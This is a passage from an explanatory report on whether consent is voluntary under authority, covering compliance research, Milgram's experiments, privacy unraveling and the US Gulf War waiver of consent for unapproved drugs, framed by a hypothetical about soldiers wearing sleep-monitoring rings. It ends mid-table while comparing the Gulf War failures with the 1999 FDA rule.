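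The participants were mostly students, the asker was an undergraduate they didn't know, they got their phones back after five seconds, and nobody's promotion depended on the answer. Schlund and colleagues did not vary the asker's power, but they suspect that a polite phrase may not be enough for someone with less power. Chowdhary (2023) also questions whether workers can meaningfully consent to sensors when their employer asks. Cole, however, would have to wear the ring for months, which gives more reason than the students had to think about it and more time to reverse the decision. The experiments show that people often agree to things they would rather refuse, but the 92% is not an estimate of how many soldiers would do so.

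### What the person asking doesn't notice

People who make requests also misjudge how others will respond. In the six studies in *If you need help, just ask* (2008), people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree to a direct request for help. The last study, which looked for the reason, found that people seeking help thought about how much trouble helping would be, and paid less attention than potential helpers did to how awkward it would be to refuse.

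A sergeant with this blind spot could say "anyone who didn't want a ring could have told me" and mean it. That sincerity matters because, in the model that Appelbaum and colleagues propose, pressure makes consent involuntary only if someone intends the pressure. A sergeant can put heavy pressure on a platoon without intending to, and will then take the soldiers' wearing the rings as proof that they like them.

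The mistake seems to depend on asking in person. In two studies in *Ask in Person*, people who emailed requests to strangers overestimated how many would agree. Schlund and colleagues note that indirect channels such as email can make agreement more voluntary. An employer who wants honest answers about a monitoring system might therefore do better to send a form than to ask at each desk. But employees will know who sent the form, and a manager's email is much harder to ignore than a stranger's.

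Bohns and Rachel Schlund have since found that people who ask for consent consistently overestimate how well informed the other person feels, according to *New article in OBHDP (February 5th, 2025)*, a summary by the journal's editors. The summary gives the example of Verizon New England, which in the early 2000s required employees to use company phones with GPS tracking. The employees formally consented, but later questioned whether they had understood how much the company could see, including where they went off company property. The research included live interactions and surveys of hiring managers, and the people asking also overestimated how likely employees were to stay, according to HRM Asia's *Employee consent goes beyond legal compliance*. Bohns's explanation is that people who know the material well assume they have explained it clearly.

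### Orders

Most research on authority concerns demands rather than requests. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as a willingness to meet the demands of a legitimate authority even when they conflict with one's own values. Obedience is a special case of compliance, which is any favourable response to a request.

In the early 1960s at Yale, Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience. A participant playing the teacher read word pairs to a learner and had to give an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage every time. The learner was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the teacher could hear the learner's recorded cries from another room, and 65% of participants continued to an apparently lethal 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality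 replication*.

That figure comes from one of more than twenty versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Obedience depended heavily on the situation. People obeyed more when the experimenter was legitimate, consistent, directive and close by, when the learner was farther away, and when nobody urged them to stop. A sergeant who talks to the platoon face to face every morning meets several of these conditions.

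Milgram's explanation of obedience is less widely accepted than it was. He came to think that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists rival explanations: openly defying an authority breaks a social norm, the participants were taken by surprise, and people tend to continue what they have started. Each could apply to Cole, who is already wearing the ring and would have to take it off in front of the person who handed it out.

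Milgram's obedience experiments are hard to replicate because researchers can no longer ethically put unsuspecting people through the full procedure. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) used 14 professional actors, who stayed in character and did not know everything that would happen. Other researchers use virtual reality. Both methods protect the participants, but people who know that the victim isn't real face a milder conflict than Milgram's participants did.

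Milgram's participants believed that obeying meant hurting someone, whereas a soldier who wears a sleep ring hurts nobody, so the experiments are a poor guide to how many soldiers would accept monitoring. They are more useful for understanding where the pressure to obey comes from. The experimenter could not demote, dismiss or imprison anyone, and the participants could have walked out, so a good part of an authority's influence can work without any threat of punishment. The experiments may also be relevant to AI that overrides people, since the soldiers at My Lai faced a conflict much closer to the one Milgram's participants faced.

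### Soldiers who refused

Large numbers of British troops have refused a vaccine their commanders recommended. In 2003 the armed forces offered anthrax vaccine to personnel going to Iraq and asked for their consent. Dr Moonie, a defence minister, told Parliament that personnel received a leaflet, a video, a briefing from a commanding officer, a chance to speak to a doctor, and time to decide (Hansard, 2003). King's College London's *Why do UK military personnel refuse the anthrax vaccine?* (2008) reports that, among 5,302 personnel, 22% of those who deployed around the invasion refused, as did 59% of those who deployed later.

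The early refusers mostly distrusted the way the armed forces had asked. They thought the information was poor, worried about side effects, and wondered why the armed forces handled this vaccine differently from the routine ones. The later refusers mostly no longer believed that anyone would attack them with biological weapons. Because refusal nearly tripled between the two periods while the ranks and the chain of command stayed much the same, many of these soldiers must have been weighing the risk for themselves.

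Murphy, Hull and colleagues (2007), in *Anthrax vaccination in a military population before the war in Iraq*, found that commissioned officers were more likely than other ranks to accept the vaccine. If fear of superiors explained most acceptances, one would expect the opposite, although officers may feel pressure to set an example. The vaccine gives the commander no further information after the injection, whereas the ring produces a new score every morning.

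Of 3,171 British soldiers in training who were asked to join a study of dietary supplements, 3,168 agreed, according to *Supplement use by UK-based British Army soldiers in training*. The researchers took unusual care to avoid pressuring them. The investigator wore civilian clothes and told the soldiers that nobody could identify them and that refusing would not harm their careers. The soldiers' own military staff stayed away during data collection. Joining an anonymous study of supplements is a small thing to ask, so perhaps almost nobody minded. But we can't tell from these figures how many soldiers were willing and how many agreed because they thought soldiers in training don't refuse.

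Researchers have seldom asked soldiers about taking part in research in a way that could show whether they felt free to refuse. Townsend, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Military personnel perspectives on participating in health research*, searched for studies of what military personnel think about joining research and found ten, all American and most of them with veterans. The main reasons for joining were a wish to help others, a duty to comrades and personal benefit. They acknowledge that these views come from people who agreed to take part in a study. So do those in *US Military Service Members' Reasons for Deciding to Participate in Health Research*, in which 18 service members discussed 34 experiences of research. A soldier who joined a study because refusing seemed impossible might well call that duty. Heward and Li (2026) use the slang word "voluntold" for such cases in the Australian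 forces.

Keeping superiors out of recruitment seems to reduce the pressure to agree, at least among civilians. In *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, students on a surgery rotation widely said they felt no pressure to join a trial. They thought it important that the rotation's director had taken no part in recruiting them, and one said that a request from the director might have made them "a little more inclined" to agree.

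### When silence gives the answer away

That safeguard fails if the superior finds out who refused. Some British health and social care workers interviewed for *COVID-19 vaccination beliefs, attitudes, and behaviours among health and social care workers* reported that their managers had access to lists of unvaccinated staff. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) warns that soldiers who decline enhancement technologies may look disloyal or less prepared, and may lose assignments they want. In both cases people draw conclusions about those who refuse, and the conclusions can get worse as fewer people refuse.

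The law professor Scott Peppet applied this idea to privacy in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). In his account, people with something good to show, such as a clean medical record or an impressive credit score, disclose it first because they get better treatment in return. Others then have to disclose too, because people will think badly of them if they stay silent. People who try to keep secrets come to look as if they have "something to hide", according to a review of the article in Jotwell.

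Economists call this unraveling. In a simple example, ten soldiers wear rings that score their readiness. Their scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and each soldier sees only their own. The commander invites them to share their scores but does not insist, and assumes that anyone who withholds a score has the average score of all those who withhold.

At first nobody has shared, so the commander assumes that each soldier has the average of all ten scores, which is 55. The soldiers with 60 or more look better if they share, so they do. That leaves the scores from 10 to 50, which average 30, and now the soldiers with 40 and 50 are better off sharing. This continues until only one soldier has not shared.

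| Scores still withheld | Score the commander assumes | Who shares next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 55 | 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 |
| 10 to 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last soldier gains nothing by sharing, but the commander now knows that score too. Nobody has threatened anyone, and the commander may have asked only once. The soldier who scored 100 shared gladly, but the one who scored 20 shared because eight others already had, and would probably have preferred that nobody did. In the abstract of *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet describes this as converting disclosure "from a consensual to a more coerced decision". Neither the Belmont Report's definition of coercion nor Nozick's covers this case, because both require a threat.

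A commander could reply that this is a good result. Somebody has to drive the night convoy, and it shouldn't be the soldier who scored 10. That is a strong argument if the score measures fitness to drive and only tired soldiers withhold their scores. But Cole may withhold a score of 90 because what Cole does at night is private. A commander who thinks only the worst sleepers withhold their scores will treat Cole as one of them.

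The full chain depends on several assumptions. The soldiers must know their scores, be able to prove them, and lose nothing by sharing. The commander must know who has a score and must think less of those who withhold it. If any of these fails, the chain can stop early:

- Sharing has a cost. Suppose each soldier dislikes sharing as much as losing 12 points in the commander's eyes. The soldiers on 10, 20 and 30 then keep their scores private, because the soldier on 30 would get the equivalent of 18 by sharing and gets 20 by staying silent.
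- Some soldiers have no score. Suppose ten more soldiers have broken rings or never received one, their readiness also averages 55, and the commander can't tell them from the soldiers who are withholding. Everyone from 50 up shares, but the average for those who are silent then settles at about 46, so the soldiers from 10 to 40 have no reason to speak up.
- The commander is less suspicious. If the commander goes on assuming 55 for every silent soldier, only the top five share.

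The most obvious rule is to ban the commander from asking for scores, but that may not be enough. The soldier who scored 100 can still mention it over breakfast, which can lead the others to share their scores too. A rule that keeps the scores from the commander, or forbids using them to hand out assignments, does more because it removes the reward for sharing. It works only if the soldiers believe that the commander is following it.

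## What happened when the US military waived consent in the Gulf War?

When the British armed forces offered anthrax vaccine to their troops in 2003, they accepted that some would refuse. In 1990, as it prepared for war with Iraq, the US Defense Department decided that it could not accept refusals. It asked for a waiver of consent, which is an authority's permission to give people something without asking them. Officials and congressional investigators argued about the waiver for years, leaving an unusually full record of the reasoning behind it and of what happened to the soldiers.

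### Two products without approval

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the United States sent nearly 700,000 troops to the Gulf over the following months. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own citizens, and US planners feared it would use biological weapons too. They had two products that might help, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, had not approved either for this purpose. Both were therefore investigational drugs, which doctors normally can't give without a person's informed consent.

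The first was a tablet, pyridostigmine bromide. Nerve agents such as sarin and soman disable an enzyme that the body uses to switch off nerve signals, and the uncontrolled signals can kill. Pyridostigmine temporarily binds some of this enzyme, and nerve agents cannot attack the enzyme while it is bound. The tablets protect soldiers only if they take them before an attack and inject two antidotes, atropine and 2-PAM, after it. Exposing volunteers to nerve agents would have been unethical, so the evidence that this worked came from animals.

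Doctors had long prescribed pyridostigmine for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, at much higher doses than the military planned to use. The Pentagon considered this good evidence that the drug was safe. In *Is Military Research Hazardous to Veterans' Health?* (1994), the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs questioned whether it showed the drug was safe for healthy people, pointing out that some diabetics need doses of insulin that could kill a healthy person.

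The second product was botulinum toxoid, a vaccine against the bacterial poison that causes botulism. Laboratory workers had used it for years, but the FDA had not approved it for anyone. The stock was nearly 20 years old. A full course began with three injections over twelve weeks, and tests had detected no protection in people's blood after the first two.

### Treatment or research?

Pentagon officials met the FDA in August 1990 and asked for immediate relief from the consent requirement. They added that a Pentagon directive allowed the military departments to order the use of unapproved products themselves, though this was not their first choice. *The History of the Interim Rule*, part of a study by the research organisation RAND, suggests that they held back from using the directive partly because they wanted a civilian agency to endorse the decision.

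A 1972 law barred the Defense Department from spending money on research that used people as experimental subjects unless they had given informed consent in advance. If giving troops the tablets was research, the department needed their consent regardless of what the FDA said.

A Pentagon lawyer argued in a memorandum that giving troops the drugs was not research. The department defined research as a systematic investigation designed to produce general knowledge, and the aim here was to protect troops with the best treatment available. The lawyer also argued that Congress had passed the law in response to scandals such as the government's syphilis experiments in Alabama and brain surgery on prisoners, without gas attacks in mind. The memorandum noted that the FDA already let doctors treat some seriously ill patients, including people with HIV, with drugs that were still in trials.

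Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who testified to the Senate committee in 1994, replied that good intentions do not turn an unproven drug into a therapy. He considered the military's use of these products research because it had given them to large numbers of people, in some cases for a new purpose, and in a desert where nobody had tried them.

The two sides relied on different reasons for protecting research subjects. One is that researchers may use people for the benefit of others, and the Pentagon could fairly say that it was not doing that. The other is that research subjects face risks nobody yet understands, and so did the troops, whatever the purpose of the tablets. The same disagreement over what to call research could arise with AI monitoring. A sergeant who hands out sleep rings to improve the platoon's readiness is not doing research by the Pentagon's definition, even if nobody knows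 whether the fatigue score works.

### "Military combat is different"

Drug law required consent for investigational drugs even when doctors used them as treatment, unless asking was "not feasible" or was contrary to the person's best interests. On October 30, 1990, Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, wrote to ask the government to recognise combat as such an exception. FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) reprints his letter.

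Mendez wrote that the department believed strongly in informed consent in peacetime, "but military combat is different". He held that if a soldier facing nerve gas refused a treatment, excusing the soldier from the mission was "not an option", and sending the soldier into danger unprotected would be indefensible both militarily and ethically. By this reasoning, the soldier had to be treated regardless of what Mendez called "personal preference".

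The argument has some force because a soldier's refusal affects other people. A driver who collapses in a gas attack may kill everyone in the vehicle, and armies do not let soldiers patrol without a helmet just because it is uncomfortable. But everybody knows what a helmet does, and soldiers can take it off at the end of the day. Mendez's reasoning also assumed that the products worked and that refusals would be common enough to matter, though nobody had asked the soldiers.

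"Not feasible" was an odd description of the problem. Until then, the FDA had allowed doctors to give an investigational drug without consent only when a patient was close to death and could not communicate, there was no time to reach a representative, and no approved treatment was as likely to save them. The soldiers in the Gulf were awake and could answer, and the difficulty was that they might say no. *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives*, another part of the RAND study, quotes the FDA's 1997 acknowledgement that the waiver was based on a fear that refusals could jeopardise the mission.

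### The Interim Rule

The FDA agreed with Mendez on the main point but added protections for the soldiers. It published what became known as the Interim Rule on December 21, 1990, with immediate effect. The rule allowed the FDA's commissioner to waive consent under these conditions:

- The Defense Department had to ask about one product at a time, for one military operation that involved combat or the immediate threat of it.
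- A review board had to approve the use of the product without consent.
- There could be no satisfactory alternative.
- Withholding the product had to be contrary to the soldiers' best interests.
- The waiver would end after a year, or when the operation ended if that came first.

The commissioner also had to consider what the troops would learn about the product's risks and benefits, and the department had to collect data on its use. The FDA insisted that military need alone was not enough to waive consent. It reasoned that the military could send soldiers into combat whether they liked it or not, so letting them refuse the only protection available would be bad for them as well as for their comrades.

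The review board was the Army's own, so it belonged to the institution that wanted the waiver. A Pentagon official later told a presidential committee that the board's main task had been to decide whether a service member's right to choose outweighed the need to protect that person and others. An outside board might have given the same answer.

The best-interests condition was harder to meet than it looked. In December Mendez (1990), in *Letter from Enrique Mendez, Jr., M.D., Department of Defense*, told the FDA that withholding the tablets from "any threatened individual would be contrary to that individual's best interests". In August, Army scientists planning to give four volunteers the same dose for three days had excluded people with asthma, ulcers, or heart, liver or kidney disease, and had arranged for the volunteers to stay in hospital overnight. Those volunteers faced no nerve gas,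 so even a small risk was hard to justify, whereas a soldier with asthma might still have been better off with the tablets in a gas attack. But that depended on the soldier, and according to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, nobody screened the troops for these conditions.

Whether the tablets helped also depended on which gas Iraq used. In *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*, Sidney Wolfe accused the Pentagon of telling the FDA that the tablets helped against soman while leaving out evidence that they could weaken the antidotes against the nerve agents sarin and VX. Iraq was known to have sarin. Wolfe directed health research at Public Citizen, a campaigning group that had sued to stop the waiver. Part of his accusation is inference. Army scientists had reported the problem with VX at a conference in August 1990, but their paper on sarin appeared in a journal only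 in February 1991, a month after the waiver, and Wolfe reasoned that they must have had the results earlier. The experiments were on animals, like nearly all the evidence in favour of the tablets. If Wolfe was right, a soldier who knew the science could have had a sound medical reason to refuse.

### What the troops received

The FDA granted waivers for both products on January 8, 1991, and the air war began on January 17. Courts later declined to overturn the waiver policy, but the FDA revoked the rule in 1999.

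The military handed out the tablets in packs of 21, enough for a week, and each unit's commander decided when to order people to take them. Nobody knows how many people took them. *The History of the Interim Rule* gives a figure of more than 250,000, while the Senate staff estimated about 400,000. In one corps, doctors who looked after 41,650 soldiers reported that about half had side effects, most of them tolerable, and that 483 sought medical help.

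Some people fared much worse. Carol Picou, an Army nurse, told the Senate staff that the tablets caused incontinence, drooling and blurred vision from the third day. The symptoms stopped when Picou missed a dose, but a commanding officer ordered Picou to keep taking the tablets and watched to make sure. Picou blamed the tablets for permanent health problems. Whether they contributed to the illnesses that many veterans later reported is disputed, but that doesn't settle whether Picou should have been free to stop taking them.

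Not everyone followed the orders to take the tablets. Of the 73 tablet users in the Senate staff's survey, 14 said they had not taken all of them. Air Force crew members told the staff about similar tests in the 1980s, in which anyone who reported side effects risked losing flight pay. They said many of their colleagues quietly skipped the tablets. Their account conflicts with the surviving records of those tests, which describe proper consent. If the crews were right, the researchers did not get consent, and their data were unreliable because people who could not openly refuse had a reason to hide that they were skipping tablets.

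### How the vaccine became voluntary

The vaccine reached only about 8,000 people. When the supply arrived, Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, changed the plan and let people decline. It didn't tell the Pentagon, which apparently found out only after the fighting stopped.

General Robert Belihar, who was Central Command's chief surgeon, later told the presidential committee that there seemed little point in making the vaccine compulsory because there was not enough for everyone. The Pentagon said it was also left voluntary because commanders had no intelligence to show who was most at risk, and because they were worried about rumours that the military was forcing troops to take experimental vaccines.

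This decision damages the argument for the waiver. Mendez had said that commanders could neither excuse people who refused nor send them into danger unprotected, yet they sent about 99% of the troops into danger without the vaccine. The shortage explains that. But once Central Command had decided to let people choose, asking for their consent proved feasible, even in the middle of a war.

Soldiers may not really have had a choice. In 1994, Senate staff reported on interviews with 150 Gulf War veterans, some of whom had also received the anthrax vaccine. The FDA had approved that vaccine, so the military could order people to take it without a waiver.

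| Product | Official position | Veterans who reported receiving it | Said they were told they could not refuse | Said they received no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxoid vaccine | Voluntary, by Central Command's decision | 17 | 15 (88%) | 13 (76%) |
| Pyridostigmine tablets | Consent waived | 73 | 54 (74%) | 63 (86%), on side effects |
| Anthrax vaccine | Approved, so no waiver needed | 68 | 58 (85%) | 61 (90%) |

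These figures can't show how common the experience was, because seventeen people are very few and the sample was not typical. Of the 150 veterans, 136 said they had been ill since coming home, and ill veterans may be more likely than healthy ones to remember that they had no choice. Some veterans may also have confused the two vaccines, since 25 of the 150 had received an injection without knowing what it was.

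Still, the Pentagon could not rebut the veterans' accounts. It conceded that some units may have kept following the original, compulsory plan, and it could not find the signed consent forms. The three products had different legal positions, yet the veterans described them in much the same way. A private waiting for an injection cannot know what each headquarters has decided, and will probably assume that this injection is compulsory like the others.

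### Conditions that the military did not meet

A waiver takes away soldiers' right to refuse, but other protections are supposed to replace it. An outside agency checks the decision, someone tells soldiers what they are taking, and doctors track what happens to them. In the FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997), a senior official told the Pentagon's acting head of health affairs that much of this had not happened.

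The commissioner had waived consent for the tablets because the Army promised, in a letter dated the same day, to inform all military personnel of the risks and benefits. The Pentagon admitted it had not managed to do this. In its own survey, 47% of respondents said they received inadequate information. It had also promised to collect reports of side effects, but its main effort was a questionnaire sent after the war to the heads of 42 Army hospital units. Only 23 replied, and most of them misunderstood a question about how many people they were responsible for.

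Vaccine records were no better. The plan required medical staff to enter every dose in the person's permanent record, but they did not, because the list of units that received the vaccine was secret. The number of doses shipped did not match the number used and returned. The FDA could not confirm that anyone had given informed consent to the vaccine.

The FDA concluded that the military had an "underlying inability" to meet its obligations, and explained that the officials who made promises to the FDA did not control the commanders who had to keep them. Central Command's decision on the vaccine shows the same lack of control, though in that case the commanders gave the troops more freedom than Washington had promised, at least on paper.

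The Pentagon blamed a lack of time, since it had only nine days between the waiver and the war. That explains much of what went wrong, but not why problems with information and records persisted in Bosnia in 1996, when the Army offered troops an unapproved vaccine against a tick-borne disease and asked for their consent. The FDA found that one briefing described the vaccine as very safe and extremely effective and left out the possible risks, and that the permanent records of 141 of the 588 recipients did not mention the vaccine.

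A committee that President Clinton set up to study Gulf War veterans' illnesses judged the episode more kindly. It found in 1996 that the Pentagon and the FDA had "deliberated carefully" and responded in an orderly way to a real threat. It also criticised the record-keeping, recommended long-term medical follow-up, and complained that the FDA had taken years to reconsider its interim rule.

The RAND study went further and defended the waiver itself. *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives* rejects some bioethicists' argument that the Nuremberg Code allows no exceptions to consent, on the grounds that it is absolutist and ignores what enemies might do. It argues that the military must protect its people and its ability to fight, and that using unapproved drugs as treatment without consent can be justified. The study attributes the failures in the Gulf largely to poor execution, which it says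 damaged the reputation of a reasonable policy.

That distinction is fair up to a point. If Iraq had used soman and the tablets had saved thousands of people, few would now care about the missing forms. But the rule applied only to combat or the immediate threat of it, so the protections that replaced consent had to work in the same conditions that the Pentagon blamed for their failure. Many soldiers took the tablets without consenting or being informed. *The History of the Interim Rule* calls the failure to inform the troops perhaps the most telling of all, because the authority to waive consent "throws a heavy burden on the obligation to inform".

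### Summer clothing and Operation Whitecoat

The military did ask for volunteers in two earlier programmes that the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs examined, with very different results. During the Second World War, the armed forces used about 60,000 personnel to test mustard gas and lewisite, two chemical weapons that blister the skin. Recruiters invited many of them to try summer clothing in return for extra leave.

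In 1944, Nathan Schnurman, a 17-year-old sailor, volunteered for a test in return for a three-day pass. It turned out to mean sitting in a locked gas chamber in protective clothing and a mask. During the sixth session he felt ill and asked over the intercom to come out. The corpsman refused because the experiment was not finished. Schnurman asked again, was refused again and passed out. The military swore participants to secrecy and threatened some with prison if they told even their family doctors. As a result, many could not explain their later illnesses.

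Operation Whitecoat began in the 1950s at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where researchers exposed people to infectious agents. The first subjects were enlisted volunteers, who staged a sit-down strike to get more information about the dangers. The researchers then recruited conscientious objectors from the Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination. At least 2,200 took part over the following decades. The Senate staff judged that Whitecoat, unlike most of the studies in their report, was "truly voluntary".

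They gave little evidence for this, mentioning that church leaders called the men "conscientious participants" and that at least one congregation had held reunions for them. The reunions suggest that the men who attended had few regrets, but not that they could easily have refused. The men were still soldiers, and the alternative to Whitecoat was presumably another military duty, which may have been worse. It is also a little uncomfortable that the researchers responded to a strike over information by finding different volunteers.

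Even so, the two programmes make a useful comparison because several common explanations for why consent fails don't account for the difference between them. Both took place within the military hierarchy, and both were dangerous. The sailors' reward of extra leave was modest, and would have been acceptable if the job really had been testing shirts. Their consent failed because they had agreed to something else, which the judges at Nuremberg would have called fraud or deceit, and because Schnurman could not withdraw his consent when the truth became clear.

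The Adventists also wanted to serve without fighting, and Whitecoat let them do that. Their church approved and was outside the chain of command, so they could consult someone other than an officer. An outside adviser would probably help Cole decide about the sleep ring too, if the adviser was willing to support either accepting or refusing it.

The military's needs also differed. Whitecoat needed only some volunteers, so it could go ahead if any particular man declined. The Gulf War tablets were meant for everyone under threat, so each refusal counted as a failure. The botulism vaccine was also meant for everyone under threat at first, but became voluntary when there was too little to go round. The people in charge offered a choice when they could accept refusals. But 15 of the 17 vaccinated veterans said they never heard about the choice.

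## What did the courts and Congress change afterwards?

Three days after the FDA waived consent for the tablets and the vaccine, a soldier serving in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe. He lost, but over the next fifteen years Congress, President Clinton and a later group of anonymous plaintiffs changed who may override a soldier's refusal and what that person must do first. Court rulings have still left soldiers with very little chance of compensation when the military acts without their consent.

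### The soldier who sued

Doe made three arguments. First, the law let doctors skip consent only where asking was "not feasible", and it was feasible to ask soldiers. For example, the instructions that came with the tablets could have said that people were free to decline. Second, another law barred the Pentagon from doing research on people without their consent. Third, giving someone an unapproved drug against their will took away their liberty without due process of law, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

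Judge Stanley Harris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Doe v. Sullivan* on January 31, 1991, two weeks into the air war. He called the use of the drugs the kind of military decision that courts do not second-guess, and added that Doe would have lost anyway. Like Mendez, he thought that refusals would leave commanders with no good choice, so it was rational to give the drugs to everyone. He did not ask how many soldiers would have refused.

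Harris also held that the Pentagon was not doing research. It had to collect data on how well the drugs worked, but he reasoned that this did not make a combat decision a scientific study, because its main purpose was military.

The war was over by the time the appeal court ruled in July. The government argued that Doe was too late to challenge the waivers for this war and too early to challenge any for the next. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, rejected that argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991). A waiver lasted a year at most unless the FDA renewed it, and neither agency had to announce it, so soldiers might have no chance to sue before they received the drug. Ginsburg also rejected Harris's view that the courts should not review the Interim Rule, because Doe was by then challenging a rule made by a civilian agency, not an order given in the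 field.

Doe still lost. Until 1990, the FDA had treated consent as "not feasible" only when a patient could not give it. Doe's lawyer argued that the words could mean nothing else, and conceded that Doe would lose if the court found them ambiguous. The court did find them ambiguous. Courts at that time had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and the judges thought it reasonable to say that combat could make consent infeasible. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024, so a court hearing the same case today would have to decide for itself what the words meant, which would give Doe a better chance.

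The judges rejected the other two arguments on narrower grounds than Harris had. They said the research law limited the Pentagon and therefore could not invalidate an FDA rule, so they did not decide whether giving troops the drugs was research. The constitutional argument failed because Doe had to show that no possible use of the rule would be lawful, and the judges considered its use in the Gulf lawful. They left open the possibility that a future waiver would be unlawful.

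Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought there was nothing left to decide now that "the war has ended and the troops are home." The majority conceded that the dispute was not highly likely to recur, but a closely related one began within seven years, when the Pentagon ordered troops to take the anthrax vaccine.

### Why injured soldiers rarely get damages

Doe sought an injunction, but a soldier who has already been harmed is more likely to want compensation, and the law is much less favourable to those claims.

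The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, roughly as they could sue a private person. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Feres v. United States* (1950) concerned three soldiers harmed on active duty. One, Feres, died in a barracks fire that his executor blamed on a defective heating plant. Army surgeons left a 30-inch towel in the second man's abdomen. The third died after allegedly careless treatment by Army surgeons.

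The justices decided that soldiers cannot use the Act to claim for injuries "incident to service", meaning injuries connected with their military service. Justice Robert Jackson gave several reasons. The Act made the government liable only where a private person would be, and no private person can raise an army. It also applied the law of the place where the injury happened, which made little sense for soldiers, who cannot choose where they serve. And Congress had already provided pensions and other payments for them. The third man's widow stood to receive more than $22,000 from these payments, while state law would have capped her damages at $15,000.

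Jackson acknowledged that the Act excluded claims arising from combat in wartime, which suggests that Congress expected soldiers to bring other claims. He replied that if the Court had misread the law, Congress could correct it. Paul Figley, a law teacher who wrote a book on the Act, defended the unanimous decision before Congress in 2019 as a good-faith reading of what Congress had intended (Figley 2019). Even if he is right, the point about pensions carries less weight when the complaint is about consent. A pension makes up for a disability, but someone who took a drug without agreeing to it may have been wronged without becoming disabled.

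In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this approach to deliberate wrongs. James Stanley, an Army master sergeant, volunteered in February 1958 for what the Army said were tests of protective clothing against chemical weapons. At a laboratory in Maryland, researchers secretly gave him LSD four times that month to study its effects. By his account, which the Court accepted for its ruling, he suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it later. He left the Army in 1969, and his marriage ended a year later. The Army first told him about the LSD in December 1975, in a letter asking him to help with a follow-up study of the "volunteers who participated".

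Stanley's consent failed because, like Nathan Schnurman in the mustard gas tests, he had agreed to something other than what was done to him. The lower courts held that *Feres* barred his claim against the government, so he sued the federal officials for violating his constitutional rights. The Supreme Court had allowed such suits since 1971.

In United States v. Stanley (1987), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that soldiers cannot sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations when their injuries are incident to service. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution gives Congress, not the courts, the power to make rules for the armed forces. Stanley had proposed allowing suits unless they would affect military discipline. Scalia objected that judges could apply this test only by questioning officers about how they ran their commands, which would itself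 disrupt discipline. He described five places where the Court could draw the line and conceded that the choice among them was "essentially a policy judgment". He also considered it irrelevant whether Stanley had any other adequate way to get compensation.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, wrote that the Army had covertly given LSD to about 1,000 soldiers. He quoted a 1959 Army study, according to which claimants would have to prove that the drug had caused their injuries, and proper security could keep the Army's use of it secret. Brennan thought officials who could not be sued would feel free to do such things again. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that soldiers generally could not bring these claims, but considered what happened to Stanley "so far beyond the bounds of human decency" that it could not be part of the military's mission. Her exception would have helped Stanley but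 probably not the troops in the Gulf, since she limited it to experiments outside combat, combat training or military emergencies.

Scalia left soldiers one option, which is to ask a court to halt or prevent a violation of their rights, as Doe had tried to do. But they need to know about the violation in time. Stanley found out nearly 18 years later, too late for a court to stop it.

The *Feres* rule has changed little. In late 2019, Congress let service members claim compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice in military hospitals, but did not let them sue. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court not to hear a new challenge to *Feres* from the family of Cameron Beck. The Court declined to hear it in November 2025.

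### From the FDA to the president

Public Citizen, the group behind Doe's lawsuit, petitioned the FDA in 1996 to repeal the Interim Rule, arguing that the Gulf War had shown it to be a mistake. Congress acted before the FDA did. In 1997 it required the Pentagon to tell troops when it gave them an unapproved drug, but allowed the notice to come up to 30 days later and to be unwritten if written notice was impractical. In 1998 Congress removed both exceptions and took the decision about consent away from the FDA.

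Under Section 1107 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, only the president can now waive troops' consent to unapproved drugs, in writing and for a particular military operation. The defense secretary must personally request the waiver and, if the president grants it, justify it to Congress's defense committees. Before the first dose, troops must receive a written notice explaining that the drug is unapproved, why the military is giving it and what side effects it may have. Their medical records must show that they received both the notice and the drug.

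The 1998 law let the president waive consent if asking for it was not feasible, was against the soldiers' best interests, or was against the interests of national security. For the first two grounds, the president had to apply the FDA's criteria.

Clinton set out the procedure in Executive Order 13139 on September 30, 1999. The defense secretary must describe the threat and, for a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, estimate how likely an enemy is to use it. The FDA commissioner reviews the evidence on the drug, and the president's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion before the president decides. A waiver lasts at most a year unless the president renews it. Under the order, the president should grant waivers only when "absolutely necessary".

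Five days later, the FDA replaced the Interim Rule. According to the FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), 119 of the 134 comments the agency received called for revoking the old rule. Only two supported keeping it as it was, one of them from the Pentagon. The new rule has 18 conditions, many of which address specific failures in the Gulf.

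| What happened in the Gulf War | What the 1999 rule requires |
|---|---|
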